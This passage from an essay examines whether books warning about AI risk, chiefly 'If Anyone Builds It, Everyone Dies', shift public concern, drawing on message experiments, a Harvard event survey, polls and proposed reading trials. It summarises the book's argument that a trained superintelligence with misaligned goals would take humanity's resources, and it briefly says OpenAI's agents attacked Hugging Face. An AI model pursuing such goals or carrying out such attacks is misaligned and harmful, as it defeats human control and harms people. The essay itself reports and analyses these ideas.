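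Randomized experiments avoid some of these problems. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe. In another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, a frightening message raised people's sense of the risk most, while a hopeful one increased support for regulation most, partly because it made them think regulation would work. If books have similar effects, the bleakest ones may frighten readers most without winning the most support for the remedies they propose.

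Stories also seem to raise concern. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which stories about an identifiable victim made people more concerned, because they found those stories more vivid. The most compelling one was about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. Gawdat's yellow ball and Suleyman's seminar on home-made pathogens are also attempts to make the risks vivid, though neither includes a victim.

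*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports the closest thing to a reading trial, though its participants were AI experts instead of the public. They read short texts on AI safety, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who praised *The Coming Wave*, and liked Russell's best. Their concern rose slightly afterward, but the increase could have been due to chance. Experts have usually heard the arguments before, so the result provides little evidence of how newcomers would react.

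Warnings of extinction do badly at producing action, which is different from concern. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues had 1,063 Americans compare 18 messages on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. This method ranks messages against one another but doesn't show how many people any of them would persuade, so a message that comes last can still have some effect.

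A British experiment from March 2026, reported in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, had a similar result. The research organization Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. The top score is exactly 100, so the scores are probably percentages of the strongest effect rather than of people willing to act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. Social Change Lab had planned to run the experiment in the United States as well, according to its funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*.

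This may be because people can picture a data centre near their home and know whom to complain to, while extinction seems more remote. Engagious recommends starting with present problems, such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moving to the Hugging Face attack, and leaving catastrophe until last. Gawdat's recent interviews happen to fit some of this advice, since he now talks more about jobs and the abuse of power than about machines taking over.

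None of these experiments had people read one of the former executives' books. They lasted minutes, whereas a book takes hours to read and gives its author room to answer objections. A book might have a stronger effect than an article, but people choose which books they read, and those who most need persuading are the least likely to choose these.

### A bestseller without an executive

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025 and reached the New York Times bestseller lists. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote it, have never been technology executives. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. The book's success shows that writers can sell a warning about AI without having been technology executives.

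Like Gawdat, Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that developers train AI systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line. They expect training to favour systems that pursue goals effectively, but they think developers can't reliably choose those goals and that the goals are very unlikely to match what people want. They argue, as Bostrom does, that a superintelligence would then take the resources people need to live. They can't predict exactly how it would win, just as a beginner at chess can't predict how a program will beat him.

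Yudkowsky and Soares also ask for much more than the former executives do. They want governments to stop large-scale work on general AI everywhere, perhaps with an exception for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Suleyman rejects a general halt to AI development, Schmidt wants to manage an AI race, and Gawdat originally asked people to be kinder.

Reviewers disagreed sharply about the book. Tom Whipple of The Times found it compelling and its claims credible, but hoped they were wrong. In the New York Times, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual. Gary Marcus, who had questioned Barrat's argument in 2013, called the book thoughtful but deeply flawed. In The Atlantic, Adam Becker wrote that the two men were "not grifters", unlike many of the loudest voices on AI, but "just wrong". Becker could not point to their investments, as critics of Suleyman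 or Schmidt can, so he had to attack the argument itself.

Unlike the former executives' books, this one has been the subject of a small study, though the study looked at a talk rather than at reading the book. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people chose a range for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies continued largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys, and their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

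| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The event had most effect on people who had heard little or nothing of the argument before, which is encouraging for anyone who writes for the general public. But they made up only 16 of the 89, and the audience as a whole already thought disaster about as likely as not. The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put the chance at 5 per cent in answer to a similar question. Books on AI danger probably attract the same kind of people as the talk did. The fall among experts comes from two people, so it could be chance.

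Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of the study's limits. The study had no control group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous survey. The only follow-up survey was on the same evening, so nobody knows whether the change lasted a week. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced. Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study.

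Polls show no clear effect of the book on national concern about AI. Pew found that the share of Americans who are mainly concerned rose from 50 to 52 per cent between June 2025 and June 2026, a change within its margin of error. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, three to four weeks after the book was published, and found that 48.6 per cent considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but it has no comparable figure from the month before. The Observatory found that the share of people who think of AI as a cause of extinction rose from 15 to 24 per cent between April 2024 and December 2025. The book came out near the end of that period and may have contributed to the rise, but so may many other things.

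Trippenbach and colleagues think the book's title could backfire, because people reminded of death tend to get defensive and cling to their existing beliefs. They ran their test five weeks after the book was published, and extinction was still the weakest theme. But at Harvard, nobody with little earlier knowledge lowered their estimate after hearing the same message at length. People may dismiss a slogan but still listen to the argument behind it, especially if they chose to attend.

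A year after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is much closer to the book's demands than to anything in *The Coming Wave*. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months before the bill, and Sanders cited Hinton, so the timing is weak evidence that the book influenced it.

### How researchers could find out

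A randomized reading trial would be the most direct test. Researchers could recruit people who had not read any of these books, ask about their views on AI, and then send half of them *The Coming Wave* and the other half an equally long book on an unrelated subject. They would repeat the questions after a month and after a year. They should also ask what people think ought to be done, because Suleyman wanted readers to support containment, not just to be afraid.

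Such a trial would need to be large. If half the participants would be mainly concerned even without the book, researchers would need about 1,600 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point effect. If only half of those assigned the book read it, the average effect would shrink to two and a half points, and researchers would need more than 6,000 people per group. Detecting a two-point effect, the size of McCluskey's guess, would require about 10,000 per group. Researchers would need fewer people if they used each person's earlier answers to reduce random variation, or if they paid people to read a single chapter, although a chapter is a weaker test than a book.

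A trial would measure a book's effect on its readers, but not how widely its ideas spread. To study their spread, pollsters could ask people where they first came across the idea that AI might threaten humanity, and offer films, news, podcasts, friends, books and their own use of AI as answers. If 1 per cent of 10,000 people named a book, that would be 100 people, enough to make it worth asking which book. But people often forget where they learned something, and may name a book they have only heard of. Many may have first got the idea from a film such as *The Terminator*, decades before any former executive wrote about it.

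Publication dates could also help, because translations of a book come out months or years apart in different countries, while news about ChatGPT or Hugging Face reaches them all at about the same time. If concern rose in each country soon after its edition appeared, and not before, the book would be a plausible cause. This comparison would require frequent polls that use the same question in every country, and a book that sold enough copies to have an effect the polls could detect.
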